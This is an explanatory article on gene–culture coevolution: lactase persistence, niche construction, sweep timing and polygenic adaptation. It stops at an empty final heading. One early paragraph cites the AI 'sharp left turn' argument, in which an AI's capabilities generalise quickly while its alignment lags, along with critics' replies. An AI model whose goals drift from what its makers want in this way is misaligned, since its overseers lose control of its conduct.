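# Gene–culture coevolution and whether human culture escaped natural selection

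## Two kinds of inheritance and the question between them

Gene–culture coevolution is the process in which culture changes natural selection on genes and the changed genes in turn affect culture. Culture here means information that affects behaviour and that individuals learn from one another, such as a language, a recipe, a way of sharpening a stone or a rule about whom one may marry. The textbook case is dairying, which gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed similar histories for the human hand, the brain, speech and temperament, but the evidence is very uneven. The mathematics goes back to two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and one by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these books laid the foundations of the modern field.

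Researchers disagree about whether genes or culture leads. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that "genes hold culture on a leash". Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, takes this to imply that a culture that strays too far from what human biology requires either comes back into line or dies out. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich holds nearly the reverse. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* quotes him as saying that cultural evolution has been the "central force" behind human genetic change for hundreds of thousands of years. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, reviewed the research and concluded that culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution. A stronger claim, whose truth depends largely on how it is interpreted, is that human knowledge and technology developed so fast that they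 escaped natural selection altogether.

The stronger version matters to people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI), because both sides of one debate assume that culture outran selection. Proponents of the "sharp left turn" argument cite humanity's rapid rise as a warning that an AI's capabilities could start to generalise widely and fast while its alignment (its fit with what its makers want) does not keep up. Their best-known critics reply that humans rose because learned knowledge built up across generations, a process that AI training lacks.

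### Genes

A child gets its DNA from its two parents, and no neighbour or teacher can add to it later. When a stretch of DNA differs between people, each version is called an allele. For example, cilantro tastes of soap to some people but not others, and alleles of the gene OR6A2 underlie the difference. Parents pass these alleles to their children whatever the family cooks.

Natural selection acts on such a difference only if it affects fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring of the carriers of an allele or trait. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional fitness advantage per generation of one allele over its alternative. With *s* = 0.05, carriers leave on average 105 surviving offspring for every 100 that non-carriers leave. Let *p* be the allele's share of the population now and *p′* its share a generation later. Ignoring the complication that people carry two copies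 of most genes,

*p′* = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *ps*)

so an allele at 10 per cent moves to about 10.4 per cent. One generation does very little, even with an advantage that geneticists would consider large. Directional selection, which keeps pushing the same way over many generations, can carry an allele from rare to common, and that rise is a selective sweep. The starting point matters as well. Sometimes a useful allele has to arise by mutation first. At other times it is already in circulation when conditions change, as part of the population's standing variation, and selection can begin at once.

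Allele frequencies also change by chance. Each parent passes a random half of their DNA to each child, and some people die childless for reasons unrelated to their genes. This causes genetic drift, random change from one generation to the next, which is larger in small populations. Migration changes frequencies too. *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) cites genomic studies suggesting that drift and migration have profoundly shaped human genetic variation and may have mattered more than positive selection. A change in an allele's frequency is therefore poor evidence of selection until researchers have shown that drift and migration are unlikely to explain it.

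Single alleles with large effects are the easy cases. Height, or a taste for risk, depends on a great many alleles that each do almost nothing, and for these researchers use a polygenic score. They measure how strongly each allele goes with the trait in living people, use that association as a weight, and add up:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *x* is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *w* the weight. The weights are the weak point. *Reading tea leaves?* (2019) uses tea drinking as its example: one could find alleles that go with drinking more tea, total them for each person and compare the averages of two nations. But scores built from data on a single population should differ among populations anyway, so a gap in tea scores need not explain a gap in tea drinking. As *The language of race, ethnicity, and ancestry in human genetic research* (2021) puts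 the problem, a Dutch and a Japanese person may have very different scores and much the same trait. A farmer who died 5,000 years ago differs from a modern volunteer in ancestry and in nearly everything about daily life, so the same caution applies to scores that researchers calculate from old bones.

### Learning from others

Families acquire the habit of cooking with cilantro through social learning, which is any way one individual picks up information from another, including imitation and teaching. A cook may learn the habit from a parent (vertical transmission), from an older person outside the family, such as a teacher (oblique transmission), or from friends of the same age (horizontal transmission).

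The mix varies with what people are learning. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, surveyed 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. On religiosity, students' answers had a correlation of 0.59 with their parents' and 0.41 with their friends', where 1 would be perfect agreement. For time spent on screens and enjoyment of them, the correlation was slightly higher with friends (0.23) than with parents (0.17). These correlations measure resemblance, which can have causes other than influence, because people choose friends who resemble them and parents pass on genes as well as habits.

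Whom children learn from also varies between societies. Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, followed 59 children in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. Children of the Nyangatom, who herd cattle and defer to elders, learned more from parents and other adults. Children of the Koygu, who regard themselves as hunters and live close together in large villages, learned more from other children. The difference between herding and foraging may not explain this contrast, since *The life history of learning* cites work on the Aka of central Africa, foragers whose children learn mostly from their parents until about twelve, while the children of neighbouring farmers turn to peers and other adults much earlier.

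Whether culture can escape natural selection depends partly on who learns from whom. If people learned only from their parents, a habit that reduced the number of children would tend to die out, because fewer children would learn it. Learning from anyone else removes that check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's example of Italian women in the nineteenth century, whose average number of children fell from about five to two. Natural selection can't plausibly explain the drop, because these women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women learned to prefer small families from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation.

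Culture also has a much shorter generation time than genes. In Waring and Wood's comparison, a genetic generation runs from a parent's birth to a child's, which takes two to three decades, while a cultural generation runs from learning something to passing it on, which can take seconds. People can also set out to solve a problem, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful.

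Many animals have culture in this sense, but only humans unambiguously have cumulative culture, which builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 66 years between the Wright brothers' flight and the moon landing as an example of how quickly culture can accumulate. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that at some point in prehistory, the stock of techniques grew so large that no single person could master much of it, and people came to depend on one another's knowledge.

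### The loop

Researchers cannot always study the two systems separately, and *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* gives two reasons. What a person learns may depend on that person's genes, and the spread of a cultural trait may create or alter selection on genes. Together they make a loop:

1. A practice spreads because people learn it from one another.
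2. The practice changes who leaves more surviving children.
3. Allele frequencies shift towards the alleles that those people carry.
4. The shift affects what the next generations can do or are inclined to learn, and so which practices spread next.

Step 2 is an example of niche construction, in which organisms change their environment and so change the selection that they and their descendants face, as beavers do by building dams.

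People who find that cilantro tastes like soap are presumably less likely to copy a recipe that calls for it. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, use this case to show how a gene can bias what its carriers learn. But there is no reason to think that cooking with cilantro affects how many children anyone has, so the process stops at step 2.

Stone tools are a better candidate for the full circuit. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, traces it through the evolution of the hand. The oldest known tools are about 3.3 million years old and were probably used to get or prepare food. In experiments, people today with a stronger precision grip and longer fingers use sharp flakes more efficiently. If the same held for early toolmakers, those with such hands would have had more to eat and more surviving children, and later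 generations would have had hands fit for harder techniques. Hand-axes need a forceful grip that cradles the stone. A bony projection at the base of the middle finger's palm bone steadies the joint under load, and *Homo erectus* had it by 1.42 million years ago.

The account is coherent, but some of its steps are better supported than others. The experiments measured cutting, not reproductive success. Hand-axes appear roughly 1.8 million years ago, and Key concedes that the bony projection may have made them possible or may have evolved because people were already using them. This difficulty is common because step 4, in which the genetic change affects culture, is the hardest to demonstrate. Kasser and colleagues observe that many studies have in effect stopped requiring it. These studies show that culture altered selection on a gene but leave open whether the altered gene affected culture.

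Culture can also change a population's genes without selection. Off the eastern tip of New Guinea, islanders have long exchanged shell necklaces and armbands around a ring of trading partners, the kula. Men traditionally made most of the voyages. Kasser and colleagues describe a genetic survey in which the kula islands differed clearly in DNA inherited through mothers but much less in the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. This is probably because travelling men fathered children on the islands they visited, although the genetic links seem to be older than any archaeological trace of the kula. The explanation doesn't require any allele to have been better than another, so it has no bearing on whether culture escaped natural selection.

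### What "escape" could mean

The claim that culture escaped natural selection can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The claim that culture escaped natural selection may mean that genes responded too slowly. Selection was acting, but practices changed again before allele frequencies had changed much. *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* points out that a cultural environment has to last many generations before it can become a source of selection. The claim gains support if a practice that clearly affected survival appeared and disappeared while the frequencies of the relevant alleles barely changed. A rise in such an allele soon after the practice began, too steep to be explained by drift or migration, counts against it. Failing to find such a rise is weaker evidence for the claim than it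 seems. In Fogarty and Otto's models, selection on a learned practice can interfere with selection on genes when particular alleles and practices tend to be inherited together, which leaves fainter marks in the genome than usual.

Alternatively, culture may have removed the selection. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the examples of eyeglasses and surgery, which correct poor sight so that it need no longer reduce the number of children people have. This is relaxed selection, in which differences in a trait come to matter less because something else makes up for them. Kasser and colleagues suggest three signs to look for in skin colour, where clothing and diet may have taken over some of pigment's role: more genetic diversity at the relevant genes, a build-up of mildly harmful alleles, and a date that matches the cultural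 change. If people with the supposedly protected trait still have fewer surviving children, the claim fails for that trait. Allele frequencies could stay unchanged over a few centuries whether selection had vanished or had too little time to act, so telling the two apart requires counting children.

A narrower claim is that genes changed but the traits that steer culture did not. Digestion and resistance to disease could have evolved quickly under farming while the traits that direct cultural change (what people want, whom they copy, how well they learn) stayed the same. A long list of selective sweeps would then be consistent with escape, provided that none of them affected learning, language or temperament. Directional selection on alleles that affect those traits, after culture had begun to matter for survival, would refute this claim. Waring and Wood see a hint of such selection in stone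 tools, which changed extremely slowly for nearly two million years and then ever faster. They infer that genes had limited the capacity for culture and that the limit later gave way. This evidence is suggestive at best. Larger or better-connected populations might have had the same effect on the tools, and Key dates several novelties, including hand-axes and bone tools, to well within the slow period. Claims about steering traits in more recent times are even harder to check, because minds do not fossilise and the evidence has to come largely from polygenic scores.

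Finally, escape may mean that cultural variants undergo a selection of their own, in which some spread because people learn, keep or pass them on more, regardless of their effect on fitness. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, and the Italian families are a clear example. The disagreement is over how much freedom it gives culture. Richerson and Boyd argue, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that copying prestigious people is beneficial on average, so natural selection could favour the disposition to copy even though it sometimes spreads harmful habits. Genes would then constrain how people learn, but not each habit they pick up. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that people may learn these dispositions too, which would reduce the genes' influence. Variants that kept spreading for many generations while reducing the number of children people have would be evidence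 that culture is independent. Culture is less independent if such variants regularly fade, or if inherited biases determine which variants spread. Even a habit that does spread while reducing family size can bring selection back in. If some people resist having small families for partly genetic reasons, they will leave more children than their neighbours, and the loop starts again at step 2.

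## How a cultural practice changes selection on genes

Two variables are enough to show how a practice changes selection: *p*, the favoured allele's share of the population, and *c*, the share of people who follow the practice. Suppose the allele gives an advantage *s* to people who follow the practice and makes no difference to anyone else. Milk drinking comes close to this, because adults are unlikely to benefit from being able to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, unless they have fresh milk to drink (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009, *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*).

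If carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to follow the practice, a share *c* of the carriers have the advantage and the others have none. The allele's average advantage is therefore about *s* times *c*, and the earlier formula becomes

*p′* = *p*(1 + *sc*) / (1 + *psc*)

Each generation multiplies the allele's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1 + *sc*. Suppose the allele starts at 1 per cent and gives carriers who follow the practice a fitness advantage *s* of 0.05. If 90 per cent of people follow the practice (*c* = 0.9), the allele reaches about 45 per cent after 100 generations. If only 20 per cent follow it (*c* = 0.2), the allele is still below 3 per cent by then, even though each carrier who follows the practice benefits just as much.

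When *c* fluctuates, the allele spreads almost as much as it would if *c* stayed at its average. Fifty generations at 90 per cent and fifty at zero, in any order, take the allele from 1 per cent to about 8. In the generations without the practice, only drift can make the allele rarer, because the model assumes it is harmless to people who don't follow the practice. Many alleles probably do harm those people. If the allele reduces their fitness by *d*, its average advantage is roughly *sc* − *d*(1 − *c*), which is positive only when *c* is greater than *d*/(*s* + *d*). With *s* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.01, selection favours the allele only when more than about 17 per cent of people follow the practice. If the practice keeps rising above that level and falling below it, the allele becomes more common and then rarer again, and these changes may leave little trace.

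The result also changes if carriers are likelier than others to take up the practice. Let *c*₁ be the share of carriers who follow it and *c*₀ the share of non-carriers. The allele's average advantage is now *s* times *c*₁, because it depends only on what carriers do. If 80 per cent of carriers drink milk, an allele with an *s* of 0.05 has an average advantage of 0.04, even when it is so rare that hardly anyone else in the population drinks any. The practice then spreads along with the allele, since

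*c* = *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*c*₀

If *c*₁ is 80 per cent and *c*₀ is 20 per cent, the share of the population that follows the practice rises from about a fifth to four fifths as the allele goes from rare to universal. This is step 4 of the loop, in which the genetic change affects culture.

Carriers of an allele might adopt a practice more often than non-carriers because some families happen to pass down both. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) modelled this association in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* and found that it breaks down within a few generations, since a child can get the allele from one parent and the practice from the other. In the simplest version of their equations, with no selection, the association halves every generation. For carriers to keep adopting the practice more often, the allele itself has to make it easier or more attractive, as it does if milk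 makes non-carriers ill.

### How faithfully people must pass the practice on

So far we have taken *c* as given, but it depends on who learns from whom. In a harsh case, everyone follows the practice at first, but children can learn it only from their parents, only a share *f* of practising parents' children keep it up, and families that drop it never resume it. The share of the population following the practice in successive generations is then 1, *f*, *f*², *f*³ and so on. These shares add up to 1/(1 − *f*), so the allele gets the equivalent of only that many generations of universal practice in total.

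If nine children in ten keep the practice up, the total selection on the allele amounts to ten generations' worth. An allele with an *s* of 0.05 then rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent and stops there. If 99 in 100 keep it up, the total is 100 generations' worth, and the allele reaches nearly 60 per cent. A tradition that one child in ten drops would look healthy over a generation or two, but it would do little to spread the allele.

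Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza published a fuller model of milk drinking in 1989, which Feldman and Laland (1996) summarise in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*. In this model, each person carries two copies of the gene, and one copy of the absorption allele is enough to digest milk. Three genotypes and two habits (using milk or not) make six kinds of person, and the model tracks how common each kind is from one generation to the next. A person's genotype also affects whether they start using milk.

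In the model, whether the allele for digesting milk spread depended critically on the chance that milk users' children also became users. When that chance was very high, a significant survival advantage often made the allele common within 300 generations, roughly the 6,000 years for which some populations had relied on milk. When a significant proportion of users' children gave milk up, the allele needed very strong selection to spread. Its spread also depended heavily on how common it was at the start. Over a broad range of conditions it failed to spread despite a real advantage, and learning typically slowed the response to selection. A dairying people may therefore lack the allele even if milk benefited the few who could digest it, perhaps because too few of their children kept drinking it.

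Practices need not decay, of course, because people can prefer one to another. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman let *b* be the chance that a child takes up the practice when only one parent follows it. If children of two followers always take it up and children of two non-followers never do, the practice changes each generation by

(2*b* − 1) × *c*(1 − *c*)

which has nearly the same form as the change in an allele under selection, with 2*b* − 1 in place of the selection coefficient. If 55 such children in 100 take up the practice, its effective advantage is 0.1, twice that of an allele with an *s* of 0.05 in a population where everyone follows the practice. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman think that cultural preferences are usually much stronger than natural selection on human genes, which is plausible, though they assume it and do not measure it. Their model also allows culture to win outright.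 In one of their examples the practice gives its followers a fitness of 1.1 against 0.9 for everyone else, yet it dies out because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples adopt it.

Culture can also generate unusually strong selection. Feldman and Laland describe a model they developed with Kumm of populations in which parents prefer sons and kill, abandon or neglect daughters. Suppose that parents want three sons for every daughter and do not replace the children who die. Out of 50 sons and 50 daughters, they raise 50 sons and about 17 daughters, so their fitness is two thirds that of impartial parents. Parents who conceive more sons lose fewer children, so selection favours alleles that bias the sex ratio at conception towards sons.

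But if parents do replace the daughters they lose, and raise the proportion of sons whatever the natural ratio, selection instead favors alleles that make daughters more likely. Some of the surplus sons will not find mates, so parents with these alleles end up with proportionally more grandchildren. A census of adults could show the same shortage of women whether or not parents replace lost daughters, so predicting even the direction of the genetic change requires knowing which rule parents follow.

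The speed of genetic change depended on whether the preference for sons held steady. When the whole population was biased towards sons, allele frequencies changed substantially within a handful of generations. In another run, the preference and the allele frequencies rose and fell in response to each other, and the system took several thousand generations to settle.

### Practices that act through the surroundings

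Unlike drinking milk, which benefits the drinker, some practices change selection on everyone nearby, including people who have never taken part. In West Africa, farmers who speak Kwa languages traditionally cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. Rain collects in the clearings and mosquitoes breed in the pools. Malaria becomes more common, which strengthens selection for the sickle-cell allele, one copy of which gives some protection against the disease. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman use this case to argue that tracking *c* alone is sometimes a mistake. The most important variable here is probably the amount of standing water, which depends on rainfall as well as farming.

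They therefore add a third variable, *R*, for the amount of some resource or condition in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a practice that adds to it,

*R′* = *k*₁*R* + *k*₂*c* + *k*₃

where *R* is the amount the last generation left and *R′* the amount now. The first term is what remains of the old stock, the second what the practice adds, and the third what arrives regardless, like rain. Selection favours one allele when *R* is above 0.5 and the alternative when it is below. The authors chose that switch point for convenience, and it is not an estimate of anything.

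With one set of values from the paper (*k*₁ = 0.5, *k*₂ = 0.4, *k*₃ = 0.1), *R* settles at 0.2 if nobody follows the practice and at 1 if everybody does. It passes 0.5 when about 38 per cent of people follow the practice. Above that threshold, selection favours the allele in both followers and non-followers, so everyone can end up carrying it even if some people never adopt the practice. Faithful learning within each family matters less here than in the milk model, as long as the practice stays above the threshold in the community as a whole.

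The practice's effects on the surroundings also persist after it stops. If everyone gave up the practice at once, *R* would fall from 1 to 0.6 in the first generation and to 0.4 in the second, so selection would still favour the allele for a generation after the last practitioner. The lag is longer where the old stock decays more slowly. If the practice spreads slowly, selection may work against the allele during the initial lag for so many generations that a small population loses it by chance before conditions favour it.

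### Niche construction

These models belong to a wider theory that Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman set out in *Niche Construction* (2003). It builds on the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that organisms partly make the conditions to which they adapt. In this theory, an organism's niche is all the selection pressures that its population faces. Most changes to a niche have no evolutionary effect because they don't persist long enough, or consistently enough, for allele frequencies to respond.

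The book describes two ways in which a change that organisms make to their environment can last long enough to affect selection. In the first, each generation makes the change again. Spiders' webs are flimsy, but spiders inherit genes for building them, so there is nearly always a web, and selection has had time to favour spiders that use it well. Some species, for example, build dummy spiders in their webs, probably to distract birds. In the second, the change itself persists. Earthworms alter the soil, and later worms live in the soil that earlier ones altered. This is called ecological inheritance, because descendants receive a modified environment from their ancestors along with their genes. Human practices can work in either way. People who teach their children dairy farming renew the same selection pressure each generation, while land cleared of forest can stay cleared after the people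 who cleared it have died.

Niche construction can create a selection pressure or cancel one. The web page *Niche construction in ecology* calls innovations that open up a new niche "inceptive". Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, which has probably created selection for chicks that throw out the host's eggs. Counteractive niche construction offsets an existing pressure. Fogarty's (2024) encyclopedia entry *Niche Construction* gives the example of earthworms, which dry out easily and have bodies better suited to water. Their burrowing and mucus keep the soil around them moist, so they can live on land without having adapted to it in the usual way. If people do the same with clothes and shelter, human bodies should have responded less to changes in climate than those of other mammals, as Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman predict.

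A practice can meet the definition of niche construction without changing any genes. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) require that an organism significantly modify its environment and that the modification influence selection on some population. For evolution by niche construction, they add a third criterion, a genetic response caused by the modification. They acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated such feedback for many familiar examples, including nests and burrows. Meeting the third criterion completes the loop only as far as step 3.

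### Whether it is a separate process

The theory's boldest claim is that niche construction is "a second major participant in evolution", after natural selection. Many evolutionary biologists reject this. One of them, Richard Dawkins, wrote in 2004 that the phrase "niche construction" should be "abandoned forthwith". He had already described structures such as beaver dams as extended phenotypes, effects of an animal's genes outside its body. On this account, alleles for building good dams spread because good dams help the beavers carrying those alleles, much as alleles for good teeth do.

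Dawkins's concept of the extended phenotype is hard to apply to culture because it requires alleles for the building behaviour, and nobody supposes that dairying peoples carried an allele for dairying. Laland, Matthews and Feldman add that a dam changes selection on many beaver traits besides dam-building, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, and can keep doing so after its builders die.

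*The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), which Laland, a leading advocate, wrote with Scott-Phillips and three other sceptics, is the most useful account of the disagreement. All five accept that organisms change their environments and that this affects evolution. The sceptics object to calling niche construction an evolutionary process. They define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences, produced by four processes: selection, drift, mutation and migration. Dairying made the ability to digest milk useful, and selection then made that ability more common. A change of climate could have had the same kind of effect as dairying, and no one calls climate an evolutionary process. The sceptics also complain that the definition of niche construction covers everything an organism does, down to warming the air around its body, which makes it odd to call the subject neglected.

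Laland replies that dairying differs from a change of climate because people's knowledge guides it, it changes the environment in a consistent direction, and it rises and falls with the population it affects. He also credits researchers sympathetic to niche construction and gene–culture coevolution with showing that dairying came before the genetic change, when many biologists had assumed the reverse. The sceptics answer that standard theory can explain the corrected history just as well. They want a prediction that standard theory could not accommodate, and doubt that anyone can produce one. Laland responds that a framework is valuable for what it leads researchers to look for, whether or not another framework could in principle have led to the same findings.

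A harsher exchange followed in 2017, when Gupta, Prasad and three other biologists accused proponents of niche construction theory of overselling it. In *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target*, Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) responded that they had described niche construction's role as an evolutionary process as neglected, not the phenomenon itself. They estimated that 30 to 40 mathematical papers draw explicitly on the theory and agreed that its models use standard methods. Gupta, Prasad and colleagues (2017) replied in *Feldman et al. do protest too much, we think* that biologists had used the idea to explain adaptation for decades without the label. They said they had asked which insights from the models were not already obvious from standard theory and had received no answer. But they too said they did not object to niche construction or to its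 role in evolution.

The sceptics seem to be right on the narrow point that niche construction adds no separate term to the two-variable model, since the practice affects the allele only by changing the strength of selection. The advocates are right that *c* is more than background. Where carriers adopt the practice more readily, *c* depends on *p*, and anyone who treats *c* as fixed will get the allele's history wrong. Neither side's definition changes the arithmetic or the evidence needed to show that a practice drove selection on a particular allele. That evidence consists of dates for both the practice and the allele, and a reason why carriers who followed the practice left more children.

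Whether culture let humans "escape" evolution depends partly on how evolution is defined. The sceptics count only changes in DNA, so they would not call the spread of a practice evolution if it changed no allele frequencies, however much it changed human life. Laland prefers a broader definition that includes other things people inherit, such as modified surroundings. By that definition, the spread of farming was itself an evolutionary change, even before any allele had responded to it. The advocates also deny that past selection fully explains why such practices arise. The web page *Why is niche construction contentious?* argues that all humans have an evolved capacity to learn, so that capacity cannot explain why only some populations took up dairying.

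## How fast genes can follow cultural change

A practice can transform people's lives long before any allele has responded to it. How long the response takes depends mainly on *s*. Since each generation multiplies the allele's odds by 1 + *s*, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by about *s* per generation, whether the allele is rare or common. At 1 per cent the log-odds are about −4.6, and at 99 per cent they are +4.6. Getting from one to the other therefore takes

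*t* ≈ 9.2 / *s*

generations. In years, assuming 28 years to a generation and a practice that everyone follows:

| Advantage (*s*) | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13,400 years | 25,700 years | 51,500 years |
| 1% | 6,700 years | 12,900 years | 25,700 years |
| 5% | 1,300 years | 2,600 years | 5,100 years |

If only half the population follows the practice, these times double. The 28-year generation time is a reasonable approximation. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates an average of 26.9 years, with a low of 24.9 about 6,400 years ago and a high of 29.8 about 38,000 years ago. The method relies on older parents passing on a different mix of mutations than younger ones.

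The formula ignores that people carry two copies of most genes. This matters most for dominant alleles, such as the one for digesting milk, because a single copy has the full effect. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a study of South Asian genomes, adapts the formula to dominant alleles. With a 5 per cent advantage, such an allele goes from 1 to 90 per cent in about 8,800 years but needs about 52,000 more to reach 99 per cent. By then, nearly all the remaining copies of the alternative are in people who also carry the favoured allele, so selection can't act against them. A favoured allele that is common but not universal may therefore still be under selection.

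Published values of *s* also follow different conventions. The same study estimates that the milk allele rose from 7.8 to 61 per cent in 125 generations among the Toda, a herding people of southern India. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.023 per generation, which is an *s* of 2.3 per cent for each copy of the allele. But the study's formula for alleles without dominance compares people with two copies to people with none, which roughly doubles *s*, to 4.7 per cent. *Prioritizing natural-selection signals from the deep-sequencing genomic data*, on Tibetan highlanders, leaves out this doubling, so readers can't compare the two studies' coefficients directly.

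### Traits that depend on many genes

A population can change a trait that depends on many alleles much faster than it can complete a sweep. Plant and animal breeders predict the change with

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S*, the selection differential, is the average among parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, minus the average of the whole parental generation. Heritability, *h*², is roughly the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through their genes. *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. In one wild population of red deer, females that gave birth earlier in the year had more young over their lives. *S* was −1.37 days and heritability was 0.17, so *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* predicted that births would come about a quarter of a day earlier each generation. The equation is an approximation. Houchmandzadeh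 (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that it relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose that a new way of life slightly favours tall people, so that parents average 0.35 cm taller than their generation as a whole. If heritability is 0.5, each generation is 0.175 cm taller than the last. After 40 generations, or about 1,100 years, average height has risen by 7 cm, which is about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary. The frequency of any single allele changes much less. Even an allele that added 1.4 cm per copy, an enormous effect for height, would have an *s* of only 1 per cent, and its frequency would rise from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent over the same period.

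The average can move so far without new mutations because small changes in the frequency of many existing alleles add up. If the heritable variation comes from 1,000 alleles with equal effects, each at a frequency of 50 per cent, each has to rise only to about 51.6 per cent to produce the whole 7 cm.

Selection does not usually push a trait in one direction forever. More often there is a best value, and selection weakens as the population approaches it. Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025), in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, modelled what happens when the best value suddenly shifts by a distance Λ. If the variation comes from many alleles of small effect, the distance left after *t* generations is

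*D*(*t*) = Λ × exp(−*V*<sub>A</sub>*t* / *V*<sub>S</sub>)

where *V*<sub>A</sub> is the genetic variance in the trait and *V*<sub>S</sub> is larger when selection is weaker. If *V*<sub>S</sub> is 40 times *V*<sub>A</sub>, the population closes half the gap in 28 generations, which is less than 800 years.

In this model, an allele of large effect often becomes more common at first, but selection then turns against it and eventually removes it unless its frequency passes 50 per cent before the trait's average nears the new best value. Alleles of small effect change only slightly in frequency during the rapid phase. Hayward and Sella (2022), in *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment*, found that these slight differences influence which alleles become universal during a much longer second phase. A population could adapt to a cultural change within a thousand years or so without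 any sweeps, so a shortage of sweeps is weak evidence that genes responded too slowly.

### What slows the response

Sometimes nobody in a population carries a suitable allele. Hayward and Sella use a mutation rate of about 1.25 in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. Ten thousand people have 20,000 copies of each letter, so a given letter mutates in somebody about once every 4,000 generations. Drift removes most new mutations, even beneficial ones. By a standard approximation, a mutation with an advantage of *s* survives with a probability of about 2*s*, or 2 per cent when *s* is 1 per cent. The expected wait for a mutation that survives is therefore 200,000 generations, or 5.6 million years.

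The wait for a suitable mutation is shorter in larger populations. About six million people were alive just before farming began, according to an estimate in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, and in a population of that size the wait falls to about 330 generations. It is shorter still if a mutation at any of several places in the DNA would suffice. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, compares a hundredfold increase in population to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets.

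Adaptation often doesn't require a new mutation, because selection can act on variants already present in the population. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* found that most candidate sweeps in humans look like selection of this kind. According to Hawks, the same is true of about two thirds of the more than 400 variants that Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) found to have been under selection in the past 10,000 years in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*.

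The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different limit in 1957. For a new allele to replace an old one, people without the new one must die earlier or have fewer children. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Substitution load revisited*. In a population of *N*, selection causes *s*(1 − *p*)*N* extra deaths or missing births per generation, where *s* is the strength of selection and *p* is the new allele's frequency. For an allele that starts at 1 in 10,000, the total over the sweep is about 9.2*N* in the simplest case. The total hardly depends on *s*, since weaker selection causes fewer deaths or missing births per generation but takes more generations. Haldane put the usual total at 20 to 30 times *N* and assumed that selection could account for at most a tenth of deaths. That allowed one sweep every 300 generations, so people would have completed one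 or perhaps two since farming began.

That estimate was almost certainly too low, because Haldane had measured the cost of selection against an ideal individual with every favoured allele, who is unlikely to exist. Warren Ewens's correction reduced the interval to about 20 generations for an *s* of 1 per cent. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein asked how many surplus offspring a population can lose without shrinking. Their formula gives 97 generations between sweeps if each adult leaves 1.1 offspring for selection to act on, roughly as Haldane assumed, and 13 if each adult leaves two.

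Matheson and colleagues checked the 10 per cent assumption against data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions. Selection accounted for much more than 10 per cent of deaths in all eight. People have far fewer offspring than weeds, so the number of deaths that selection requires could still matter for them. But it mainly restricts how many alleles can sweep at the same time, and it is lower for alleles that are already common. In the simplest case, an allele that starts at a frequency of 10 per cent requires a quarter as many deaths as one that starts at 1 in 10,000.

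Selection can also change direction before allele frequencies have changed much. An allele with a 5 per cent advantage rises from a frequency of 1 per cent to 2.6 per cent in twenty generations, and equally strong selection against it brings it back to 1 per cent in another twenty. *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* (Coop, Pickrell and colleagues, 2009) suggests that such changes help to explain why so few genetic variants differ greatly in frequency between populations. An allele with a 1 per cent advantage has had time to become universal since the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated. Yet among more than three million variants, only 13 that change a protein differed in frequency by over 90 percentage points between the Yoruba of Nigeria and East Asians. Coop and colleagues concluded that selection has rarely been both strong and steady for the 10,000 to 50,000 years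 that a new mutation needs to become universal. They name cultural change as one possible reason, but they also point out that adaptation through many genes would make few new mutations universal. Some researchers argue that language in particular changed too quickly for genes to follow, and *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* collects several replies to this argument.

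### Measuring the speed of culture

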